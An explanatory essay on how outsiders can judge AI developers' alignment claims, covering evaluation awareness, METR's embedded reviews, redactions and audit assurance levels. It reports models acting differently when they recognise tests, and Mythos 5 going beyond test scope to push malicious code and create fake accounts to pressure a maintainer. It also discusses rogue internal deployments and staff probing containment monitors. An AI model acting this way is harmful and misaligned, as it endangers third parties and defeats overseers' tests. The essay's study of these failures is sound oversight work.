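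Some companies now explain their reasoning much better. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) breaks the company's argument about misalignment into eight main claims and lists limitations, including that models may recognize tests more often than the company believes. But in November, Mowshowitz was still asking what score on Mythos 5.2's biology tests would have crossed Anthropic's next threshold.

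Reed and colleagues and Stein-Perlman wrote about capability, meaning what a model is able to do, and their findings apply only partly to alignment. Missing details make both capability and alignment tests hard to interpret. But a high capability score is hard to dismiss, because capability tests mainly go wrong when a model does worse than it could. In an alignment test, a model may behave better than it usually would, so the good results, which a developer most wants to publish, are suspect.

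Researchers at Simula, a Norwegian research institute, compared Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Mythos 5 with four of its earlier cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. Their *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that outsiders can't reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results, partly because these depended on internal tools or very large computing budgets. UK AISI had also found Mythos 5 about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks, and the researchers thought Anthropic's card gave this finding too little prominence, under a reassuring headline. Any patient reader can check for this kind of problem by comparing a card's summary with the rest of the card.

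### When the model recognizes the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that somebody is testing it. It is a problem for alignment tests in particular, because their purpose is to show how the model behaves the rest of the time. In the earlier Bayes example, 95% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones passed a test, so a pass raised an outsider's confidence from 50% to 90%. Suppose misaligned models instead pass 60% of the time, because many of them recognize the test and behave well. A pass is then worth much less:

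$$P(\text{aligned}\mid\text{pass})=\frac{0.5\times 0.95}{0.5\times 0.95+0.5\times 0.60}\approx 0.61$$

The test is weakened this much even if only 56% of misaligned models recognize it, assuming that those models always pass and the other misaligned models pass 10% of the time.

Measured rates of awareness can be much higher than that. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2, 2026) reported that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. If 96% of misaligned models recognized a test and behaved well because of it, misaligned models would pass slightly more often than aligned ones, and a pass would not be evidence of alignment.

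That is the worst case, and the 96% figure doesn't show that it applies to Mythos 5.2. A model can consider that it might be in a test without believing that it is, or believe it and still behave as it otherwise would, which is what Anthropic encourages its models to do. An aligned model may also be as good at spotting tests as a misaligned one, so a high rate alone isn't a sign of misalignment. Outsiders need to know how much awareness of being tested changes the model's behavior.

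In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, LessWrong user cheema (2026) argues that the Mythos 5.2 card gives little or no estimate of whether evaluation awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. For the card, Anthropic gave an AI investigator tools for reading the model's internal activity during the automated audit. A judge then scored each transcript from 1 to 10 for evaluation awareness, with 6 or more meaning that the awareness was connected to something the model chose to do. Mythos 5.2 scored at least 6 in 43% of transcripts, so awareness seems to have influenced its choices in those. The figure was 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

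This percentage can't be compared with UK AISI's because Anthropic looked for cases in which awareness of being tested affected a choice, while the institute counted cases in which the model merely considered that it might be in a test.

A developer could estimate how much a model's awareness of being tested affects its behavior by suppressing the internal signs of that awareness, rerunning the same scenarios, and checking whether the model behaves worse. Outsiders without the weights can't do this and mostly have to try to make their tests more realistic.

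Awareness of a simulation can also make a model look worse than it is. UK AISI researchers Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) point out in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* that a model which thinks it is in a simulation may do harmful things because it expects no real harm. In one of their tests, GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated. The researchers left Astra out of another set of experiments because its awareness of the simulation was too high for them to trust the conclusions.

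### What the Mythos 5 card missed

In June 2026, Anthropic described the behavior of Mythos 5 in its alignment tests as "roughly comparable to Opus 4.8", another of its models. The summary of the Mythos 5 card at first gave the alignment risk as "low", but the body gave it as "very low". Anthropic corrected the summary to match on June 25.

Five weeks later the company disclosed that Claude models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests. Its investigation, published on September 9, covered four incidents, and the one that worried it most involved Mythos 5. According to its instructions, the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it. Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, and 15 outside systems installed it.

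In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to operational failures and said the models appeared to have mistaken real targets for part of the simulation. By September, it thought instead that Mythos 5's reasoning was biased towards concluding that nothing was real, despite clear evidence to the contrary, and that the model had been reckless in pursuing its task. Anthropic also wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude had said.

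UK AISI had meanwhile seen similar behavior in its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, Mythos 5 went beyond the scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organizations. In the worst case, described in UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute found no real-world harm. It had tested seven models, and XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 out-of-scope actions.

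Nine runs in 43 is 21%, so this was not a rare fault that only a huge number of tests could have found. If each run of a similar test had the same chance of revealing it, the chance of seeing it at least once in ten runs would be

$$1-\left(\frac{34}{43}\right)^{10}\approx 0.90,$$

or 90%. But Anthropic hadn't run such a test. It acknowledged in September that it had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signals about whether the surroundings were real and had no permitted solution, and that its pre-release audit gave no warning of misalignment this severe. More runs of the tests it did have might not have helped, and someone reading the card had no way to know that this one was missing. Some of the evidence may already have been in Anthropic's files. All four incidents happened in evaluations that it regularly runs before a release, and it found the first three by searching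 about 141,000 old transcripts.

Järviniemi and colleagues later tested eight models in 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise in 60% of runs, and Opus 4.8 did so in 8%. Opus 4.8 often ran out of room for its working text, so its rate might have been higher in longer runs. The two models behaved very differently here, though they may well have been comparable on average across Anthropic's tests.

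The same researchers also found a reason why some tests could have missed the problem. They replayed the July incident in simulation and added more and more evidence that the software maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. As the evidence grew, Mythos 5 more often said, when asked, that an attack would be out of scope and would harm a real person. But when they let it carry out the task, it attacked in every run they observed, even with 16 such additions, so someone who had only talked with the model about right and wrong would probably have been wrongly reassured. An explicit warning not to attack stopped it in 22 of 25 runs.

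Newer Claude models did far better in the 100 challenges. Opus 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 1% of runs, Mythos 5.1 in 0.3% and Opus 5.5 in none. Anthropic thinks changes in training are probably part of the reason, and has some evidence, since adding alignment training reduced biased reasoning on a separate test. Järviniemi and colleagues can't confirm that explanation, because the newer models were also much more likely to raise the possibility that they were in an alignment test, which Mythos 5 did in only 2% of runs. The newer models may be better aligned, better at recognizing tests, or both.

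The results also depend heavily on the choice of test. In Anthropic's simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 was willing to do something severely harmful about 80% of the time, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 about 30% of the time. UK AISI's figures for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 were 1% or less. A developer could accurately report either result alone, but readers' impression of how safe the newer models are would depend greatly on which one it published.

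The incidents aren't a fair test of everything in the card. The usual cybersecurity safeguards were off, and some of UK AISI's challenges had faulty instructions that ruled out the intended solution. Anthropic considers such behavior unlikely in ordinary use. Mythos 5 is also only one model, and it drew scrutiny because something went wrong. Nobody makes the same comparison for cards that weren't followed by an incident. Even so, an alignment assessment is supposed to cover how a model behaves when other protections fail, and this one gave readers little reason to expect what happened.

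### The developers' case

Developers can fairly reply that critics know about many of these faults only because developers published them. System cards contain far more detail than any law has required. Anthropic also released the full transcript of the Mythos 5 incident that worried it most, so that others could build on its analysis. Simula's researchers found that Anthropic revealed more than OpenAI and Google about how its models compared with competitors' and about test material in the training data. Reed and colleagues deliberately chose three of the most detailed reports of their time, and noted that some other companies had published no report on their leading models. Studies like theirs can make open companies look worse than companies that publish nothing.

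Some secrecy is also justified, because published details can help attackers and published test questions can end up in later models' training data. A model trained on published alignment test scenarios may also recognize similar ones more easily. Full disclosure can therefore make a test easier to check but less informative when reused.

These are good reasons to withhold attack methods and most test questions, but they don't justify all the gaps. Reed and colleagues suggest that readers could learn a lot from a single example question, redacted if necessary, while the rest of the test stays private. Under STREAM, a company can also get credit for details it withholds on security grounds if a third party has vouched for them. An attacker seems unlikely to benefit from knowing what result would have changed a company's mind, or whether Mythos 5.2 behaved better when it recognized a test.

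## What do outsiders learn when a developer lets them inside?

A developer with good reasons not to publish its evidence can still show it to an outsider in confidence. METR, the non-profit that criticized Anthropic's staff survey, has reviewed material this way several times. In 2025 it read drafts that Anthropic sent, and by October 2026 six of its staff were working in Anthropic's offices.

### Reading the unredacted version

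Anthropic's first report of this kind, in the summer of 2025, was about sabotage risk, meaning the risk that a model acts on its own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. The company argued that the risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was "very low but not negligible". It gave METR redacted and unredacted drafts, shared other internal material, answered written questions and let METR interview staff. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR agreed about the level of risk but had doubts about parts of the argument and evidence. Readers got the redacted report and METR's opinion of the full one. METR also warned them that its methods would not be reliable if a developer were trying to game the review.

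In March 2026 METR reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6, again from an unredacted copy. METR agreed that the risk of the model's misaligned actions leading to catastrophe was very low but not negligible. It mainly disagreed about whether Anthropic's alignment assessment was sensitive enough. The model might have behaved better because it recognized the tests, and METR knew of some minor misbehavior that the assessment had missed, which suggested there could be more. METR also said several supporting claims were weak without further experiments. It acknowledged that it was more confident because the public had already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident.

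That last point shows a limit of reading a developer's files. An evaluator with the unredacted report can tell whether the developer has described its evidence fairly. But the evaluator can't make the tests any better at catching a model that recognizes them. In the earlier example, an honest developer announced confidence in 95% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones, so its announcement raised an outsider's confidence from 50% to about 90%. Suppose an evaluator then reads the developer's files and agrees. If the evaluator would have caught half the misaligned models that the developer missed, and never objects to an aligned one, the 10% falls to 5% while the 95% stays the same, and confidence rises to

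$$\frac{0.5\times 0.95}{0.5\times 0.95+0.5\times 0.05}=0.95,$$

or 95%. If the evaluator relies on the same tests and misses the same models, confidence stays at 90%.

### Four companies at once

METR was able to do some of its own testing for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal model, including its raw chain of thought, and told METR how they used and monitored AI inside the company. METR wanted to know whether AI agents there could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without anyone's knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but lacked the means to make one that could withstand serious security measures. METR expected that to change substantially within months.

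None of the four companies could veto the report, and METR considered this a clear improvement on earlier arrangements. But each could redact or anonymize its own non-public information, and METR pointed out a redaction only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. Each could also leave the project silently at any point before it approved the use of its information. A reader therefore couldn't tell whether a fifth company had taken part, disliked what METR was finding and left. Readers face the same problem when a developer reports no test result, because it may have a bad one that it hasn't disclosed.

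METR also acknowledged that its need for good relations with the companies affected how hard it argued over redactions. It said it sometimes dropped an unflattering claim that it couldn't firmly defend and that wasn't important to its conclusions, and that it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. METR stands by what it published, but the report wasn't designed to show which company was the least careful, which a rival deciding whether to slow down would want to know.

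### After the Hugging Face break-in

After its models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, OpenAI invited METR in. In August, METR published a short investigation of how the agents had behaved, reasoned and worked together. Unlike a reviewer of a risk report, who has to judge what might happen, an incident investigator starts from something that did happen, but still needs the company's records to find out why. METR's *Updates* show that in July it had set out which questions such an investigation should answer, what access it might need and how to share the findings. They also show that METR's president, Chris Painter, gave the US Senate written testimony on the incident in September.

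The arrangement also depends on people inside the company feeling free to talk. One of the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in October said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR.

### Six evaluators in the office

On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had started giving a METR team "employee-like access". This made METR an embedded evaluator, a third party with access close to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members have company equipment and a place to work. They can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto METR's risk analysis, but it can require METR to remove some sensitive details.

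Anthropic said it couldn't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious users and some, such as details of computing power and training, was commercially sensitive. Instead, it would let evaluators see the information and publish their own evidence and conclusions. It was also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, and was in early talks with others, including Hugging Face. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said that access matters, but so do evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests.

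Embedding evaluators could help with two problems that better documents can't solve. An evaluator who can search the company's systems may find results that nobody thought to send, such as the break-ins by its models that Anthropic discovered in old test transcripts. And someone who works beside researchers for months can pick up some of their tacit knowledge, as the laser builders did when they visited a working laser. It is too early to say how much METR's team will learn in either way.

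### How fast is Anthropic's research going?

METR was already at Anthropic when the company made that announcement, working on the separate question of how much AI was speeding up research. In its May review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR had objected that the company's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could fully automate the work.

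METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came out on November 5. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time people worked on it at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. Brinsa (2026) adds in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR saw scores for unreleased models but did not ask for or receive access to the models.

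Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. The team was not unanimous, and the estimate depends a good deal on the method:

| Basis for the estimate | Pace compared with March 2024 to October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's benchmark scores | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
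| Same scores, other ways of analyzing them | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Benchmark analysis that includes other developers' models | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement, including evidence it couldn't publish | About 2 times, with 1.3 or 3 no surprise |

The confidence interval in the first row covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. It doesn't cover the uncertainty from the choice of models or from assumptions about task difficulty. METR said most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well. Adding other developers' models might lower the estimate because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models, or because Anthropic tunes its models less to benchmarks than others do.

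Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at released models could argue that progress had jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. The scores for unreleased models made that argument much harder to believe. Mowshowitz also notes that METR's team had not expected a substantial speed-up, so it seems unlikely that the finding merely reflected their expectations.

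METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, though it was very unsure. It was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. Anthropic's staff disagreed with one another about AI's share. One told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up and now tried far more ideas, while another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal Slack polls, staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR gave these polls very little weight. Quick experiments may still have to wait for a training run, and many of them lead nowhere.

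### What METR could not publish

Anthropic could redact any non-public information in the assessment. METR could share its main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative in reaching them. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." METR listed what it had seen but couldn't describe, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

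Anthropic's reason is plausible, because a rival that learned how Anthropic had doubled its pace might copy the method, which would make the race worse and cost Anthropic money. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder who oversees Anthropic's safety policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He also said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

METR said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to put it together. This makes the redactions matter more, because other experts might have read the evidence differently. For example, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop research from speeding up further over the next year. That may be the most important finding for policymakers, but Anthropic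 redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

Many people will have seen only the headline number. AP (2026) opened its story by saying that Anthropic was developing its AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier.

Anthropic also limited what METR could investigate. Halfway through, it dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. METR had not reached a conclusion, so the public doesn't know whether the result would have embarrassed Anthropic. The public learned of the check only because METR was free to mention it.

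### Two versions of the August risk report

Anthropic had already published its own account of the speed-up in August. In a 186-page risk report, it wrote that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of ..." Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported this to investors the same day.

The private version, which METR read, was less definite. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2, and the company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low. But Anthropic also wrote in the private version that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated from figures in that version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

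The number mattered because Anthropic's safety policy has an early-warning threshold for AI-accelerated research. METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) alongside the assessment. It agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed the threshold. Five days later, Anthropic told investors it had met the threshold, though it cited what it expected from future models.

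The public sentence may well have been true. An estimate of 1.97 is below 2, and Anthropic thought its own estimate was probably on the high side. The company was also describing how much faster its research was than it would have been without AI, while METR's November figure compares the current pace with the past, whatever the cause. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would be 1.2 times the old one. AI would then be multiplying it by

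$$\frac{2}{1.2}\approx 1.7.$$

On this rough arithmetic, Anthropic could still have said in October that AI had not doubled the speed of its research.

The public version left out how close the estimate was to 2 and how unsure Anthropic was about it. If the best guess is slightly under 2 and could easily be off by a few tenths, there is a substantial chance that the true figure is above 2. A reader of "not yet by a factor of 2" would probably have thought that chance was small. The coarse scale in the staff survey could hide doubts in the same way.

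There is little sign that Anthropic was trying to deceive anyone. It gave the private version to METR, knowing that METR would publish a review, and let METR describe the difference. But the public report's wording made the company's position look safer than its own analysis did, and no reader of that report could have noticed. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, had found the August report moderately reassuring, presuming that Anthropic was not silently omitting the worst. The omission on this subject turned out to be fairly mild.

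All of this concerned the pace of Anthropic's research, so it doesn't show whether the company's models are aligned or whether its public statements about alignment leave out similar doubts. METR reviewed the August report's section on misalignment separately, in October. The comparison is still a useful test of self-reporting, because outsiders seldom see both what a developer told the public and what it wrote in private about the same question. The pace of research is also easier to measure than alignment. If a company can understate its doubts about something it has numbers for, it has more room to do so when it decides whether the risk from misalignment is "low". But it also has an extra reason to be vague about pace, since rivals would like to know the figure, and one comparison can't show which of these factors matters more.

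### Who may redact and who pays

METR has won better terms over time, mainly on what it may say about information Anthropic withholds. In its review of the February risk report, METR noted that the report relied heavily on non-public evidence, but it didn't assess whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out. For the November documents, Anthropic decided what to redact, and METR had the right to tell readers that information had been redacted and whether any findings depended significantly on it.

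This right is valuable. A doctor in the antidepressant study couldn't be suspicious about unpublished trials without a list of them. METR's table gives readers something like that list, along with the verdict of someone who has seen the hidden results. Readers can't check the verdict, but they know how much depends on it.

METR has less of a financial conflict of interest than Boeing's authorized employees, whom Boeing pays. It relies on donations, takes no funding from AI companies, and won't accept donations from employees of the leading ones. It raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. Developers do give it extensive free use of their models, as Anthropic did for the November assessment. METR could probably replace that more easily than access to internal data, which only the developer can give. METR acknowledged that criticizing redactions could affect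 its future access to companies.

The blogger SE Gyges (2026) thinks these terms leave METR with very little power. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* argues that METR has too few staff, isn't meaningfully independent, and has no authority that Anthropic couldn't take away. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks, but a bank can't dismiss its supervisors. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research center with some of those employees. Gyges doubts that an accountant with such ties to a client could legally audit it.

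Few people understand these models well enough to evaluate them, and many of those who do have worked for a developer or might like to. One member of METR's team for the November assessment, for example, had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and turned it down. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work. People also move from developers to evaluators, as Joe Benton did when he left Anthropic's safety team for METR.

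Gyges wrote in September, before the November documents. Those documents are some evidence against the charge that METR can't be critical, since METR told the public that Anthropic's wording was uninformative, that Anthropic's threshold had plausibly been crossed, and that most of the best evidence was missing. The point about authority still stands, because METR could complain about the canceled check on computing power but couldn't insist on doing it.

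### Relying on METR instead of the developer

Outsiders with inside access have found the most concrete faults by attacking a company's defenses. In March 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks trying to get past some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor and contain its internal agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. In October METR reported that one of its staff and someone from the safety group Redwood Research had also found new vulnerabilities in a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI. OpenAI says it has patched those that affected its live systems, but METR hasn't verified this, Bot Mutiny reports. Outsiders reading a risk report would learn that such monitoring exists and perhaps how strong the company thinks it is, but they would have to attack it to find its vulnerabilities.

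METR has mostly confirmed what Anthropic said about the overall level of risk. It reviewed the pilot report, the Opus 4.6 report, and the sections on automated research in the February and August reports. Each time, it agreed with the company's conclusion but criticized parts of the argument or wording. Anthropic may be better at judging risk than at explaining its judgement. But both organizations could be relying on the same reassuring fact, that millions of people had used the models without a catastrophe. METR said in two of the reviews that this had influenced it. A model that a company uses only internally won't have such a record, and internal models were the ones that changed METR's view of the pace of research.

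A citizen does better to take METR's word than Anthropic's, because METR earns nothing when a model is released and has read both versions of at least one important sentence. But the citizen still has to trust METR, which wrote after the November assessment that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal." METR researcher Ajeya Cotra, writing in a personal capacity in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), worries more generally that talk of auditing is premature while companies don't make claims that anyone could cleanly verify.

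Mowshowitz accepts the redactions as necessary to get the assessment at all, but thinks Congress should subpoena the full version. Members of Congress could then ask other experts whether METR had read the redacted evidence fairly, without publishing it or showing it to Anthropic's competitors.

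## What would make an outside audit worth believing?

Six American companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have promised to hire an outside auditor by December 31, 2026 to monitor the safety of their models. They agreed on the date at a meeting with White House officials on December 3, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump administration officials meet with signers of AI accord* (2026). The auditor could be someone who spends three weeks sending test questions to one model, or a team that spends years inside the company with access to everything. How much to believe the audit depends on which kind of auditor the company hires and who pays.

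### What an auditor would look at

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed that auditors check whether a developer's claims about safety and security are true, and judge its practices against its own policies, the law and industry best practice. The audits would cover misuse, unintended model behavior, theft or tampering, and wider social harms such as addiction. Alignment falls mostly under unintended behavior.

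They want auditors to examine the whole company, because a good result for one model is little evidence about the others. A developer's staff may be using a more capable model that isn't on sale, and that model could do harm if it is misaligned. So auditors would also look at how the company makes safety decisions and uses its computing power. A large training run that the company didn't mention should show up as computing power it can't account for.

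Such an audit requires much more access than a customer has. Depending on the audit, auditors might need the model's weights, versions of it without safeguards, training logs, incident reports, meeting notes and interviews with staff. To protect the company's secrets, they could work on its premises or devices, and only a few of them could see the most sensitive material. Companies already do something similar when they inspect each other's books before a merger. Auditors need secrecy too, so under the proposal developers could not look at the test questions or train on them without the auditors' consent.

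If a developer refuses access without a good reason, the auditors should draw an unfavorable conclusion. Unlike a regulator who hears nothing from a developer, an auditor who has asked for a particular file and not received it knows what is missing.

Several of the paper's many authors work for organizations that evaluate AI models, including METR and Apollo Research, so they stand to benefit from demand for audits. But the paper openly says that the cheaper kinds of audit can show little.

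### The four levels of assurance

The proposal's AI Assurance Levels, or AALs, tell a reader how much confidence an audit's conclusion deserves.

An AAL-1 (limited assurance) audit covers a single system and typically takes a few weeks, much longer than the three days Apollo had with Astra. Auditors query several versions of the model, with its safety filters on and off, read its chain of thought, and see a small amount of internal information. They can find dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out, and glaring gaps between a company's policies and its documents. A reader must still assume that the company told the auditors the truth and that nothing important needed more skillful testing to find. The paper's guess at the cost is $300,000 to $600,000.

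An AAL-2 audit, which offers moderate assurance, takes months and might cost $1 million or more. Auditors get some access to the model's internals, unredacted safety cases, samples of training logs and interviews with staff in several departments. They rerun a sample of the developer's tests, check that the model they examined is the one on sale, and investigate whether the model is deliberately underperforming. This should catch sloppy work and selective reporting, such as running ten tests and reporting the best three. A reader must still assume that the parts the auditors sampled are typical of the rest, and that the company isn't actively deceiving the auditors. METR's recent work at Anthropic was similar in length and in its use of interviews and internal data, but Anthropic was able to cancel one of METR's checks.

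At AAL-3, high assurance, the auditors stay for years and may examine anything. They have full access to every model, watch major decisions as the company makes them, and monitor its computing power for training runs it hasn't disclosed. Someone other than the company has to pay them. A reader must assume that the monitoring equipment works and that at least one of the auditors is honest and competent. Brundage and colleagues add that the best available alignment techniques might have unknown weaknesses, which an audit at this level wouldn't rule out.

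At AAL-4, very high assurance, auditors assume the company will cheat if it can. Several unconnected teams work separately and make surprise inspections. They take apart samples of the company's chips to look for tampering, and employees are rewarded for reporting hidden computing power. A reader has to assume only that nobody has invented a completely new way to evade the checks or broken well-studied cryptography. In January, the authors thought AAL-3 might be possible by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027, but only if large investments began soon, and they were very unsure.

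These levels mainly measure how little a reader has to rely on the company's word. For alignment, the reader also has to worry about whether the model is fooling the tests, and an audit can check the company's honesty very well while adding very little evidence about the model's.

In the earlier example, 95% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones passed a test. Suppose an outsider starts at 50% and thinks there is a 20% chance that the developer would report a pass whatever happened. On hearing of a pass, the outsider's confidence should be

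$$\frac{0.8\times 0.95+0.2}{(0.8\times 0.95+0.2)+(0.8\times 0.10+0.2)}\approx 0.77,$$

or 77%. If an auditor confirms that the developer ran the test and reported it honestly, confidence rises to 90%. That is a big improvement. But if 60% of misaligned models pass because they recognize the test, the same confirmation raises the outsider's confidence only from 59% to 61%. For a model that is good at spotting tests, an auditor who designs a better test is far more useful than one who proves that the developer reported the old test accurately.

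### Checking claims or producing evidence

An auditor can verify a claim only if it is precise enough to be proven false. Cotra argues that developers' claims about losing control of AI are nowhere near that precise, and that no company has published a set of claims covering all the important questions. There is also no settled way to measure whether a model would try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, but their training may have taught the models only to do well on those benchmarks.

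Cotra would rather have outside evaluators produce evidence than verify claims. Like scientists, they would come up with hypotheses about the risk, find creative ways to test them, and publish as much of the evidence as possible. Readers would still have to trust the evaluators not to lie, but they could use the evidence to form their own judgement on hard scientific questions instead of relying on the evaluators'.

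Cotra expects three benefits from this. First, developers would learn from one another, which is hard to do privately because there are legal and social obstacles to sharing details with a competitor. They already read each other's system cards for ideas about training and monitoring, but the cards seldom give enough detail to copy. Second, scientists outside the companies could properly join debates about safety standards. They have as much to lose from a catastrophe as anyone and less to gain from speed, so Cotra thinks standards written with their help would weigh safety against speed differently. Third, people could judge the evaluators. If an evaluator publishes only a verdict, nobody can tell whether it investigated carefully or whether the company picked it for being friendly.

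As with system cards, publishing some of the evidence could help attackers or rivals, or spoil a test for later use. Brundage and colleagues conclude that transparency alone can't establish trust, and that experts will have to read some material in confidence on everyone else's behalf. Cotra partly agrees, and expects redactions and staff shortages to keep any investigation from being fully transparent. METR's report on the Hugging Face break-in, for example, described its methods in an appendix but left out its prompts and code.

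Her essay appeared in September. In November, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative about the pace of the company's research. This shows that a plan to publish evidence can go badly when the evidence is valuable to competitors. Evidence about alignment may often be easier to release. A transcript of a model ignoring its instructions is embarrassing, but it usually doesn't help a rival build a better model, and Anthropic did publish the full transcript of its most worrying incident.

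Cotra disagrees with Brundage and colleagues less than their language suggests. Brundage and colleagues also say that outsiders do little verification at present, partly because companies haven't made specific enough claims, and that nobody has agreed on detailed criteria for an audit. They want auditors to choose their own measurements instead of merely confirming the company's. The two sides differ mainly over what readers should get. A regulator making a decision can use a verdict if it comes with its level of assurance and a list of what the auditors didn't see, but a rival or a scientist needs the evidence.

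Cotra has the better argument about which should come first. An auditor could verify a claim that a model takes unauthorized actions in fewer than one in 10,000 coding tasks. But somebody first has to find out whether that rate matters, how to measure it, and whether it stays the same when the model detects no monitoring.

### Who pays the auditor?

Most auditors work for the company they are judging. The best evidence on how this affects their reports comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where the law required heavily polluting plants to submit an environmental audit every year. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Audit teams had to renew their certification every two years, a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and auditors could lose their certification over inaccurate reports. But a plant could buy a report for as little as $200 to $300. Taking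 the pollution readings usually cost more than that, so auditors were probably making up some of the readings.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year experiment that they ran with the state's pollution regulator. It covered all 473 plants in two industrial regions that had to have these audits. Half of the plants, chosen at random, carried on as before. For the others, the researchers changed four things:

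1. They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee, high enough to cover the real cost of taking the readings.
3. A separate technical agency went back to the plant unannounced and repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the agency's.

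Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. Under the new system, false reports of this kind were 80% less common, which would put them at about 6%. Some auditors worked for both groups of plants at the same time, and they reported more truthfully under the new system. So the new system improved reporting without requiring more honest auditors.

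Average pollution in the reformed group also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which stood to lose the most from accurate reports. This is encouraging for AI because it suggests that believable audits can change what companies do as well as what outsiders know.

The experiment can't show which of the four changes did the most, since the researchers introduced them as a package. They have some weaker evidence that paying for accuracy helped on its own. Repeat visits are probably more powerful than a 20% rate makes them sound. If an auditor falsifies ten readings and each has a one-in-five chance of a repeat, the chance that the agency repeats at least one of them is

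$$1-0.8^{10}\approx 0.89,$$

or 89%. Something similar would be fairly easy to do in AI. A second team could rerun a random fifth of an auditor's tests, and would soon notice if the auditor had softened the results.

Repeat checks can make AI auditors more honest, but they can't improve a poor test of alignment. The agency in Gujarat could put an instrument in the same chimney and get the right answer, whereas a second AI auditor who reruns a test that the model recognizes will get the same misleading answer as the first.

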